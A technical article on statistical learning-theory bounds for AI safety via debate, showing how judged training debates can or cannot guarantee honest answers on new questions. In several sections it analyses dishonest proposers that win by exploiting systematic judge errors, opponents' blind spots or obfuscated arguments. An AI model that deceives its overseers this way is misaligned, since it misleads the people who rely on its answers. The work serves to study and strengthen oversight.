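# Generalization bounds for debate: from judged training games to honesty on unseen questions

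## What a bound on honesty from judged debates would say

Debate is a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers are hard for people to check. One system, the proposer, answers a question, and another, the opponent, objects to the answer. A judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate one, reads the exchange and accepts or rejects the answer. Training rewards the proposer when the judge accepts the answer and the opponent when the judge rejects it, adjusting each system to win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, in the hope that honest answers would be the proposer's best strategy, even on subjects where the judge could not have found the answer alone.

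Judges can only judge a finite number of debates, and the finished system will meet questions that none of those debates covered. A generalization bound is a theorem that takes a system's results on a sample of questions and gives a guarantee, at a stated level of confidence, about its results on new questions from the same source. A bound on honesty from debate requires two inferences. The first is from old questions to new ones, and statistical learning theory helps a great deal with it. The second is from winning debates to giving correct answers, and more data does not justify that inference.

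### The format and the notation

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument without surveying beaches, prices and temperatures. Because each player chose the arguments they thought strongest, the line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching one game to the end and counting the score.

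The theorem behind the analogy says that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge of the same speed who only checks a proposed answer and its supporting evidence can reach only NP, a class most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Real debaters do not play perfectly and real judges are not algorithms, so Irving and colleagues base the practical case on the empirical claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

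In the original game both players offer answers. A version in which only one player does is easier to analyse, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes it. Given a question, the proposer commits to an answer. The proposer and opponent then alternate arguments for a fixed number of turns, with the proposer defending the answer and the opponent attacking it. The judge, called the verifier in papers on proof systems, decides which answer the transcript supports, and the proposer wins if that is the answer it proposed.

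The proposer has parameters θ and the opponent has parameters φ. The training set consists of m questions drawn independently from a probability distribution D. The pair holds n judged debates on each training question, and these can end differently because language models choose their words partly at random. The training rejection rate, R̂, is the share of all these debates in which the judge rejects the proposer's answer. The expected rejection rate, R, is the probability that the judge rejects the proposer's answer in a debate on a new question drawn from D.

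The quantity that matters is the honesty rate H, the probability that the proposer gives the correct answer to a question from D. Honesty here means outputting correct answers, whatever the motive, which is the narrow sense used in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A proposer that makes a sincere mistake therefore counts as dishonest on that question, and a scheming one that happens to be right counts as honest. H depends on the proposer and the truth, whereas R depends on the proposer, the opponent and the judge, and the truth affects R only through what those three do.

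### A debater fixed in advance

Suppose first that we fix the parameters of the proposer and the opponent before drawing any questions. We then draw m questions from D, hold one debate on each, and score a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The scores are independent draws with unknown mean R, and R̂ is their average. We need to bound how far R̂ can be from R.

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 answers this for any independent quantities confined to a fixed range. For scores between 0 and 1, the probability that R exceeds R̂ by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). Set that probability equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to tolerate, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

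R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

Seldin (2025) gives the full proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. The proof starts from the exponential of λ times the total shortfall of the scores below their mean, where λ is a positive number. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor) bounds the chance of a shortfall of at least mε by the average of this exponential divided by e^(λmε). Since the scores are independent, that average is a product of m separate averages, each at most e^(λ²/8) because each score lies between 0 and 1. The resulting bound, e^(mλ²/8 − λmε), is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2mε²). Without independence, the product step fails and the theorem no longer holds.

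Estimating R to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence means ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the formula gives m = ln(20)/0.02, or about 150 judged debates. If the judge rejects 6 of the 150, a rate of 4%, then with 95% confidence the pair's rejection rate on new questions is at most 14%. A guarantee that R is neither much higher nor much lower than R̂ takes about 185 debates. Greater precision requires many more debates, about 600 for 5 points and about 15,000 for 1 point. Greater confidence requires fewer additional debates. Going from 95% to 99.9% at the original 10 points raises the count only from 150 to about 350.

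The calculation does not depend on the size of the debaters. It treats a debater as a coin, so a network with a trillion parameters is no harder to assess than a coin.

The 150 debates have to concern 150 different questions. With ten debates on each of fifteen questions, only the fifteen question averages are independent of one another, and the same formula gives a margin of 32 points. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), which is the source of the notation of m questions and n samples per question, finds the same asymmetry for language models. Past a certain point, extra samples per question barely improve the guarantee, which depends mainly on m.

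### Why training breaks the calculation

Training selects a debater's parameters θ from an enormous set of possibilities, based on how debates on these same questions turned out. Seldin compares this with choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. A poor archer will occasionally hit the bullseye, and with enough poor archers, one of them probably will.

The same thing happens with debaters. A debater that loses half its debates has about one chance in a thousand of winning ten in a row. If a thousand such debaters each play ten debates, winning and losing independently of one another, the probability that at least one wins all ten is about 62%. Keeping the debater with the best record then selects one whose rejection rate is zero on those ten questions but still one half on the next question.

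Seldin also gives an example in which the failure is certain rather than likely. A learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day, and may use any rule that assigns "odd" or "even" to each ID. The sample contains half as many draws as there are students. The learner can fit the sample perfectly by memorising it, but the resulting rule can do no better than guess on the remaining students, who make up at least half of the total. Its expected error is therefore at least 25%. With 300 students and 150 draws, a careless use of Hoeffding's inequality would have given an upper bound of 10% on the error. A proposer that memorised the winning answers to its training questions, and guessed on other yes-or-no questions, would fail in the same way.

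Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), traces the error in this reasoning to the order of the quantifiers. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for each debater taken singly, the set of samples on which its record is misleading is small. But the inequality doesn't identify those samples, and they may differ from one debater to another. Every sample could therefore be misleading about the debater that training would choose from it, without violating the inequality. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) likewise cautions that the formula above is not automatically a guarantee when the same data are used to fit and evaluate the model.

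One solution is to test on questions kept back from training. If we freeze θ and φ, then draw 150 new questions and judge 150 new debates, the debater is again fixed before the questions are drawn, so Hoeffding's inequality applies in full. This no longer holds if someone uses the results to choose between, for example, twenty saved versions of the debater, because the chosen version then depends on the test questions. The test also uses judging time that could have gone into training, and, as Nagarajan observes, it doesn't explain why the learner does well on questions it never saw.

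The alternative is a bound that holds on the same sample for every debater that training could have produced, including the one it did produce. This bound is looser than Hoeffding's, and how much looser depends on the richness of the policy class, which theorists measure with quantities such as VC dimension. Both approaches put an upper limit on R, but neither bounds H.

### From rejections to dishonest answers

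Consider one fresh question from D. If the proposer answers dishonestly, then either the judge rejects the answer or the judge accepts it. The probability of a dishonest answer is therefore the probability of "dishonest and rejected" plus the probability of "dishonest and accepted". The first of these cannot exceed the probability of a rejection of any kind, which is R. Write F, for false acceptance, for the second. Then 1 − H ≤ R + F. Nobody observes R directly, but it equals the training rejection rate plus whatever separates the two, and so

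1 − H ≤ R̂ + (R − R̂) + F.

The dishonesty rate on new questions is at most the rejection rate on training questions, plus the generalization gap, plus the probability that the proposer gives a dishonest answer and the judge accepts it. The only slack is the probability that the judge rejects an honest answer. The bound holds for any debaters, judge and training method. It only splits the dishonesty rate into parts, but this shows which evidence is relevant to each term. The training log gives the first term, and learning theory can bound the second or a held-out test can estimate it.

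Unlike the first two terms, the third cannot be measured from verdicts, however many there are. A record of every question, answer, objection and verdict in a million debates could come from a world where every answer the judge accepted is correct, or from one where a tenth of the accepted answers are false and the opponent and judge missed the flaws. If the debaters and judge behave identically in both worlds, the two records have the same distribution, and any statistic computed from them has the same distribution in both worlds. The protocol of Lechner and colleagues allows for this difference between verdicts and truth. The debaters receive the verdict after every round but never see the true answer, which is recorded out of their view. The paper counts mistakes, where the proposed answer differs from the truth, separately from losses, where it differs from the verdict.

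A bound on honesty needs a premise from outside the verdicts, such as the central claim of Irving and colleagues that a false answer should be easier to refute than a true one. That claim may well be right, and if it is, the two worlds are not equally believable, because false answers should have drawn more rejections. The theoretical work on debate is largely a search for good premises of this sort.

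The premise must cover the opponent as well as the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs protocols that are sound, meaning that the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s < 1/2, however clever the proposer is. If a protocol is sound, the judge rejects at least a share 1 − s of dishonest answers, so 1 − H ≤ R/(1 − s). With s = 1/3, a rejection rate of 3% on new questions would cap dishonesty at 4.5%. But soundness is defined for debates against a specified honest opponent, and here the opponent is the trained φ. If φ has not learned to find the flaw, even a judge who would have recognised it at once if shown it will accept the answer.

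*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger premises. Its arguments must not depend on a small set of evidence, and its proposer must make only claims that it can actually settle. Under those conditions, a high expected payoff to the proposer implies correct answers with probability at least 1 − 5ε, for a small error parameter ε. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a toy model in which the required premise can be stated exactly. It defines the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, separately from the players' payoffs. Debaters reveal features of the world one at a time to a judge who reasons perfectly but has limited patience. If the answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal all the relevant ones, and optimal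 play leads to the truth. If it depends on more, the winning answer can be wrong even though the judge makes no reasoning error.

When correct answers are available, F can be measured, and one early experiment comes close to isolating it. Irving and colleagues had two players debate which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a small network, saw only the pixels the players chose to reveal, and could name the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. One player was honest and the other was committed to a false digit. They took turns revealing six pixels in total, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The players were search procedures with full access to the judge rather than trained policies, so their play involved no generalization gap, yet the liar still won 11.1% of the time.

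Some lies were particularly easy to get away with, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9, probably because the rules allowed players to reveal only inked pixels. An honest player could not point to the blank patch where an 8 would have had ink. Systematic errors like these are the main worry. Buhl and colleagues argue that the judge's random errors should average out over training because they favour no particular answer, whereas systematic errors repeatedly reward the same falsehoods. A proposer trained to win will find those falsehoods and use them.

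Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and its main claims correspond to parts of the inequality. One is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much expected payoff by changing its policy. Expected payoff is an average over D, which training only samples, so this claim depends on the generalization gap. Another is that debaters at such an equilibrium are mostly correct, which is a claim about F. For evidence on the judge, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where people can compare verdicts with known answers, but they concede that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can verify.

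The inequality assumes that new questions come from the same distribution D as the training questions. If they come from a different distribution, the bound needs a fourth term, equal to the increase in the dishonesty rate from D to the new distribution.

### A debater that wins 99% of its training debates

Suppose a proposer wins 99% of its training debates but answers dishonestly on 10% of new questions from D. Its record on 1,000 new questions might look like this.

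| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 895 | 5 | 900 |
| Dishonest answer | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The training rejection rate contributes 1 percentage point to the bound. The judge rejects 3% of answers on new questions, so the generalization gap contributes 2 more points. False acceptances contribute 7.5. The sum is 10.5 points, half a point above the true dishonesty rate, because it also counts the 5 honest answers that the judge rejected.

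Most of the loss, then, would remain even if the proposer generalized perfectly. Perhaps the proposer writes long derivations whose errors φ cannot find, or repeats a misconception that the judge shares. If it did the same on its training questions, the judge accepted those answers too, and training reinforced a way of winning that carried over well to new questions. A larger m would shrink the 2 points but not the 7.5. In the table, this opponent and judge also let through 75 of 100 dishonest answers, far more than soundness of one third would allow.

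A different proposer could have the same two headline figures for the opposite reason. Suppose it memorised much of its training set, and on new questions the judge rejects all 100 of its dishonest answers and accepts all 900 honest ones. The terms are now 1, 9 and 0. More training questions would probably help this proposer, and a held-out test would reveal the memorisation. About 1,700 fresh debates give a margin of 3 percentage points, which is enough to tell a rejection rate of 3% from one of 10%.

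Anyone who ran that test and saw only the verdicts would prefer the first debater, which wins 97% of its new debates, to the second, which wins 90%, although both are wrong equally often. This preference could do harm, depending on how people use the system. Irving and colleagues note that people may skip the debate after training and take the proposer's answer, in which case either system gives users 100 wrong answers per thousand questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the opponent running and trust an answer only if the opponent points out no flaw. If the operator withholds every answer that the judge would have rejected, the second debater, the memoriser, gives users no wrong answers, while the first gives them 75 per thousand questions.

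## Theorems for debaters drawn from a limited class of policies

Hoeffding's inequality handles one debater chosen before the questions. If training can only ever produce one of K proposers, a short argument extends the guarantee to all of them at once. Keep the opponent and the judge fixed for now, hold one debate per question, and write R(θ) and R̂(θ) for the expected and training rejection rates of proposer θ. For any single proposer, the probability that R(θ) exceeds R̂(θ) by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So the probability that any of the K records misleads by that much is at most K·e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every proposer in the class satisfies

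R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + √( (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Since the inequality holds for all K proposers on the same sample, it holds for the one that training selects, by whatever method. Selection adds the term ln K to the formula. With 1,000 proposers and 150 questions, the 95% margin grows from 10 percentage points to 18. Returning it to 10 takes about 500 questions, or about 840 with a million proposers. The formula also holds for the thousand debaters who win half their debates by luck. On ten questions the margin is 70 points, so a perfect record guarantees only a rejection rate of at most 70%, which is true of a debater that loses half the time.

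The union bound doesn't account for similarity between proposers, so its penalty is the same for a thousand near-copies of one debater as for a thousand unrelated debaters. It is vacuous for an infinite class, and a single real-valued parameter is enough to make the class infinite. The classical remedy is to count patterns of verdicts instead of debaters.

### Counting patterns of verdicts

Suppose a proposer has two argument templates, a short citation and a worked derivation. It gives each question a difficulty score and uses the derivation when the score reaches a cut-off t. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but on 150 questions with different scores they produce only 151 different assignments of templates to questions. The class of such proposers can therefore produce at most 151 patterns of acceptance and rejection, out of about 10^45 possible ones. With three templates and two cut-offs,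 the limit is 11,476.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension reduces this to a single number. A class shatters a set of d questions if, as θ varies, all 2^d patterns of verdicts on them occur. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The two-template proposer has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single question on which the templates receive different verdicts, but it can't shatter two questions, because the cut-off has only three possible positions relative to them and shattering requires four patterns. A class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m ≥ d questions, which grows far more slowly than 2^m.

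We cannot simply put this count in place of K, because the sample determines which patterns are possible. The standard proof gets round this by imagining a second sample of m questions. If some debater's training record is far from its expected rate, its records on the two samples probably differ too. On the combined 2m questions there are only finitely many patterns, and for each one, swapping questions at random between the samples rarely produces a large difference. Write S(2m) for the largest number of patterns the class can produce on 2m questions. One version of the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every θ,

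R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + √( (8/m) · ln(4·S(2m)/δ) ).

For the two-template proposer, this gives a margin of 73 points at m = 150. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 11,500 questions, which is a lot for a debater with one adjustable number.

Rademacher complexity does better here, because it looks at how the class behaves on average instead of counting the patterns it could produce at worst. Give each question a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be 1 if the judge rejects θ's answer to question i and 0 otherwise. The complexity is the average, over the signs, of the largest value of (1/m)·Σ σᵢℓᵢ(θ) that any θ in the class achieves. A single fixed debater scores 0. A class that can produce every pattern scores ½, since some member draws rejections exactly where the signs are positive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ satisfies

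R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + 2·Rad + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where Rad also averages over samples of questions. A similar bound, with a somewhat larger last term, uses the complexity of the sample in hand. Cheng and Basu (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, point out that this version can be tighter than worst-case guarantees because it depends on the data.

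The complexity of the two-template proposer can be calculated by hand. Suppose the templates receive opposite verdicts on every question. Moving the cut-off past one question at a time then adds a random step of +1 or −1 to the sum, so the complexity is the average highest point of a 150-step random walk, about 9.3, divided by 150, or 0.062. The margin is 22 points, and reducing it to 10 points takes about 780 questions. If the templates receive different verdicts on only 20 of the 150 questions, the walk has 20 steps and the complexity drops to 0.021, although the VC dimension is still 1.

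A training signal can be a number rather than a yes-or-no verdict, such as the share of n debates on a question that end in rejection, or a score from the judge. David Pollard's pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension to such outcomes. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) quotes Pollard's definition, under which a class shatters d questions if we can choose one threshold for each question so that every pattern of "at or above" and "below" occurs as θ varies. Suppose a proposer uses the derivation with the same probability p on every question. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected rejection rate on a given question moves steadily in one direction and crosses its threshold at most once. With two questions there are at most two crossings, so at most three of the four patterns occur and the pseudo-dimension is 1. For outcomes between 0 and H, Cheng and Basu state the corresponding margin as a constant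 times H·√((P + ln(1/δ))/m), where P is the pseudo-dimension.

None of these measures is a count of parameters. For example, suppose a proposer uses the derivation whenever sin(θx) is positive, where x is a difficulty score. The class of such policies has only one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite.

### Rolling the dice before the debate

So far, the verdict has depended only on the question and the proposer. In a real debate, the players choose their words partly at random over several turns, and each move changes what the other player sees next. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* that supervised learning theory assumes a fixed distribution of examples, but in reinforcement learning a changing policy changes the distribution of the episodes it learns from. They address this by drawing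 all the randomness before the episode starts, from a distribution that the policy cannot affect.

To apply this to debate, we draw each question x together with a list ω of every random number the debate might use, including those behind the judge's verdict. The outcome ℓ(x, ω; θ) is then deterministic given x, ω and θ. The pairs (x, ω) are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and each θ defines a function of the pair, so the definitions above apply with "pair" in place of "question".

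The idea goes back to *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999), which studies how to choose a good policy for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. In supervised learning, one labelled example can test every hypothesis, but an episode played by one policy provides little information about another because the two may soon choose different actions. Evaluating each of K policies on its own episodes therefore takes an amount of data proportional to K, rather than to ln K as in supervised learning.

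Their solution is the trajectory tree. For an agent with two actions, the simulator generates one random outcome for each action at the starting point, then repeats this at every resulting point for H steps. The tree has about 2^H nodes, and any deterministic policy follows one path through it, so a single tree gives a return for every policy. A random policy becomes deterministic if each node also carries a number r drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the policy takes the first action when r is no greater than the probability it assigns to that action. A set of m trees has about m·2^H nodes, and two policies that earn different returns on any of the trees must choose differently at one of these nodes. A class of VC dimension d therefore produces at most (em·2^H/d)^d patterns of returns on the m trees. The logarithm of that number grows only linearly with H, so a long horizon requires few extra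 trees, but each tree doubles in size with every step.

In a six-turn debate with two possible moves per turn, a full tree ends in 64 transcripts. Judging all 64 for each of 500 questions would take 32,000 verdicts, which could then be used to score any pair of debaters restricted to those moves. At twenty turns, each question has over a million transcripts. Kearns and colleagues suggest building the tree lazily, filling in only the branches that a policy being considered reaches.

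Ng and Jordan avoided the exponential growth by making a stronger assumption about the simulator, namely that it takes its random numbers as an input. A "scenario" is a starting state plus a list of random numbers, and the designer reuses the same scenarios for every policy. When the agent has finitely many actions, the number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the VC dimension and does not depend on how complicated the environment is. The number can be small in practice. Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to train ten policies to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, and in 500 test rides the longest route was about 1.07 km. Earlier work with the same simulator had reported routes of about 7 km.

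An infinite class needs shared randomness, but a finite class does not, because the union bound holds even if each debater has its own independent randomness. In a class of infinitely many identical debaters, each with a 50% chance of winning and its own independent randomness, some will win all m training debates, however large m is.

Using the same random numbers to test every policy doesn't always prevent a policy from looking better than it is. Ng and Jordan prove this with an example in which every policy repeats one action. A starting state leads to a good or a bad state with probability ½ each, whatever the action. But in their simulator, which random numbers lead to the good state depends on the action, and so irregularly that for any finite set of scenarios, some action reaches the good state in all of them. That action looks perfect, though it is worth no more than the others. A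 simulator that ignored the action would describe the same environment and avoid this problem.

In debate, an AI judge that samples its verdict from a fixed random seed may resemble the bad simulator, because a small rewording of an argument can change the verdict that the same seed produces. Training could then find wording that happens to win on the training seeds. Scoring with the judge's probability of rejection, instead of a sampled verdict, would remove this source of luck. More generally, the relevant capacity is that of the whole map from question and noise to verdict, including the judge.

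Cheng and Basu calculate this kind of capacity for policies that act over several rounds. They study software that solves integer programming problems, but their theorem covers any process in which a policy scores the available actions at each step and takes the highest-scoring one. If the scores are linear in W weights and the policy chooses among ρ actions in each of M rounds, the pseudo-dimension is at most a constant times W·M·log ρ. This is because one question can lead to at most ρ^M sequences of actions, and comparisons between scores determine which sequence occurs. Each comparison cuts the space of weights along a flat surface. N such surfaces divide a W-dimensional space into roughly N^W regions, and the outcome doesn't change within a region. The logarithm of the number of regions gives the formula. For ReLU networks, the number of parameters times the number of layers replaces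 W, and for networks of realistic size that product is already far too large for the bound to be useful.

Cheng and Basu leave random transitions to future work. For debate, we can handle them by drawing the noise ω in advance and treating it as part of the question.

### Verdicts on debates that never took place

A bound for an infinite class refers to the verdict on every debate that any member of the class would have produced on the sampled questions, though hardly any of these debates take place. This is harmless when the judge is a program, because someone could run it on any transcript. It is less clear what the missing verdicts are when the judge is a person. Ng and Jordan caution that a physical process which the experimenter can restart does not readily provide a simulator with controllable randomness. A human judge is such a process, and also remembers the previous run. Asked twice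 about the same transcript, a judge may answer differently because they are tired or have judged another debate in between.

We could assume that each judge has a fixed response to every possible transcript and treat those responses as part of ω. The theorem then holds, but the training log doesn't directly give us R̂(θ), the quantity on its right-hand side. R̂(θ) is the finished proposer's rejection rate on the training questions, and the log mostly records debates by earlier versions of the proposer. Kearns and colleagues show how to evaluate one policy from episodes played by another that acts at random, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the horizon. If a debater chooses between two moves on each of ten turns, random play matches all of a given policy's choices in about one debate in 1,024.

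The alternative is to run the finished debaters on the m training questions again and collect m new verdicts. But m verdicts on fresh questions would give Hoeffding's margin with no capacity term. When a person judges, the bound for a whole class takes as much judging time as a held-out test and guarantees less, so it makes sense only if questions are scarcer than verdicts. The bound is more useful for reasoning about policies that nobody has trained, which is unavoidable once the opponent is also learning.

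### When both players learn

If the opponent's parameters φ also vary, the class consists of pairs (θ, φ), and its verdicts depend on both. A finite class with K proposers and L opponents has K·L pairs, so the logarithm in the bound increases only modestly, from ln K to ln K + ln L.

When the classes are infinite, limiting each player's capacity against a fixed partner may not limit the capacity of the pair. Suppose the proposer has infinitely many styles, and opponent i can get only style i rejected, on a set of questions Qᵢ. Against any one opponent, the proposers produce only two patterns of verdicts, "rejected on Qᵢ" and "never rejected". The same is true of the opponents against any one proposer. Yet if every finite set of questions appears among the Qᵢ, the class of pairs has infinite VC dimension. Cheng and Basu's theorem avoids this problem by treating the whole process at once. It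 allows several kinds of decision with separate weights, so it can cover proposer and opponent together, and both players' weights count toward W.

The second player also changes which errors matter. Suppose the proposer answers dishonestly on 10% of questions, both in training and afterwards. The opponent has memorised the flaws in the false answers to the training questions, so the judge rejects nine in ten of those answers. On new questions the opponent finds few flaws, and the judge rejects only two in ten false answers. If the judge accepts every honest answer, the overall rejection rate drops from 9% to 2%. An upper bound on R holds easily and the proposer seems to have improved, but the judge now accepts false answers on 8% of questions, up from 1%. A useful theorem must therefore bound the gap between training and new questions in both directions, and it must establish whether some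 other opponent would have done better on the new questions.

Equilibrium expresses that second requirement. Let u(θ, φ) be the proposer's expected payoff on a new question and û(θ, φ) its average payoff on the training questions, with the opponent's payoff the negative of the proposer's. A pair (θ*, φ*) is an ε-equilibrium on the training questions if neither player could raise its average payoff there by more than ε by switching to another policy in its class. Suppose that û and u differ by at most γ for every pair in the class. Then for any other proposer θ′,

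u(θ′, φ*) ≤ û(θ′, φ*) + γ ≤ û(θ*, φ*) + ε + γ ≤ u(θ*, φ*) + ε + 2γ.

The first and third steps use the fact that û is within γ of u, and the second uses the equilibrium on the training questions. The same three steps, with the payoffs reversed, apply to the opponent. So an ε-equilibrium on the training questions is an (ε + 2γ)-equilibrium on the distribution D. This also holds if the players mix several policies at random, because averaging û and u over the same policies keeps them within γ of each other.

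With payoffs between 0 and 1 and 1,000 policies for each player, about 3,500 questions give γ = 0.05 with 95% confidence. An exact equilibrium on those questions is then a 0.1-equilibrium on D. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues relies on this kind of claim.

The derivation takes ε as given, but establishing ε requires showing that no policy in the class does better by more than ε. Training a fresh opponent against the finished proposer can reveal an improvement, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The players are also in equilibrium only relative to their classes. If no opponent in the class can find a certain kind of flaw, a proposer that exploits it may be in exact equilibrium. A richer class of opponents makes the equilibrium more meaningful and increases γ for the same m.

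Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, avoid the second qualification by assuming more about what the learner sees. They train one network that takes the complete payoff table of a game and outputs a strategy for every player. The loss on a game is the most that any player could gain by deviating. Computing this loss doesn't require knowing the true equilibrium, and the loss changes smoothly with the strategies, even where a tiny change in payoffs would move the exact equilibrium a long way. Any deviating policy, inside the class or outside it, gains no more on average than the average loss.

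Their bound measures capacity with covering numbers. N(r) is the smallest number of networks such that every network in the class outputs, on every game, strategies within distance r of those of one of them. With L(h) for the expected loss of network h and L̂(h) for its loss on m training games, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ 2Δ + 4·√( 2·ln(4/δ) / m ),

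where Δ is the smallest value of √(2·ln N(r)/m) + 2r over all r > 0. The games must be independent draws from one distribution, the number of players and their sets of actions must stay the same, and payoffs must lie between 0 and 1.

In their experiments on five kinds of two-player game with 300 actions each, losses on test games were close to those on training games. For a voting game, the test loss was 0.0000055 and the training loss was 0.0000044, compared with 0.47 for random strategies. The guaranteed bound is much looser than these results. With the 17,800 games left for training and δ = 0.05, its last term alone is 0.089, not counting any contribution from capacity.

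If each debate question is a game whose actions are complete arguments, a 300-by-300 table requires 90,000 verdicts per question, and the network would need all of them as input before it could output a strategy. Debate exists because verdicts are hard to obtain, so the result is more useful as evidence that equilibrium play can generalize than as a bound for trained debaters.

### From equilibrium to honest answers

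An approximate equilibrium on D only constrains payoffs. To conclude anything about the honesty rate H, we need a theorem about the rules of the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives one that assumes an approximate equilibrium.

The protocol addresses a known weakness of debates that break a claim into parts. For example, a fast test can show that the product of two large primes is composite, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest proposer can claim that the number is prime, divide the candidate factors into intervals, and claim that each interval contains no factor. Both players know that one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which, so an opponent who has to point to the false one will usually lose.

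In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the false sub-claim. The proposer splits its claim into q sub-claims, and the opponent gives the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks one sub-claim to pursue and commits to saying whether the opponent's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. Rewards depend on how far off the probability is and whether the proposer named the right direction. The players repeat this to depth d, where a human judgment replaces the opponent's probabilities. Faced with the intervals, the opponent can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false. The proposer is no better than the opponent at telling where these probabilities are badly wrong, so it earns very little.

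Honest proposers with fragile arguments are at a disadvantage, because an opponent can spread small doubts over many sub-claims. This is why the stability condition is needed. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has probability at most t of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρt of changing. Suppose a claim rests on a majority of published studies, and two thirds support it. To overturn the majority, an opponent must discredit a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If those are picked at random, each supporting study has a ¼ chance of being wrong while the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its 99 steps has ρ = 99, since one wrong step, picked at random, is enough to change the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an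 error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a policy and the opponent responds to it. The ε + 2γ argument applies unchanged if we pair each proposer policy with the opponent's response. The paper therefore recommends updating the opponent several times in training for each update to the proposer.

Let κ be the theorem's error parameter, ε the equilibrium slack, and c = 1/ρ^(d+1). Suppose some proposer in the class can correctly settle every sub-claim of its arguments, and those arguments are ρ-stable, with each condition holding on all but a fraction κc of questions. Then at every approximate equilibrium with ε < κc, the equilibrium proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5κ of questions correctly.

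The proof compares an honest proposer's payoff with the trained proposer's. An honest proposer with stable arguments earns at least c − 2κc on average, whatever the opponent does. Against any proposer with honesty rate H, some opponent in the class can limit the proposer's average payoff to at most cH + κc. Near equilibrium, the trained opponent does at most α worse than that opponent would, and the trained proposer earns at most α less than the honest one would, so c − 2κc ≤ cH + κc + 2α. Dividing by c gives 1 − H ≤ 3κ + 2α/c, which is less than 5κ when α is below κc.

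Combining this with the learning bound completes the argument from training debates to honesty, provided that ε + 2γ < κ/ρ^(d+1). For a dishonesty rate under 10%, with ρ = 4, d = 2 and κ = 0.02, the right-hand side is about 0.0003. Even if training reached an exact equilibrium, γ would have to be below 0.00016, and with 1,000 policies per player the union bound would require more than a billion questions. Bounds that use the variance of payoffs instead of their range might reduce this number considerably, because rewards stay near zero when an honest proposer faces an accurate opponent.

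A class of 1,000 opponents would also be too small. The honesty theorem assumes that the opponent can be any circuit up to a certain size that consults the proposer at each step. The permitted size grows with 1/(κc)², which is about ten million here, and exponentially with the number of sub-claims. The theorem needs this rich class so that some opponent in it can exploit a dishonest proposer, but every addition to the class loosens the learning bound.

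*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol for the same stable problems, which avoids most of this burden by giving the opponent a fixed procedure instead of a skill to learn. The proposer states an answer to each sub-claim. The opponent checks that the argument is stable enough, and the proposer loses at once if it isn't. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. In the example of the studies, the opponent picks one of the supporting studies at random, and at least a quarter of those are wrong if the conclusion is false. Over d levels, a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever the proposer does.

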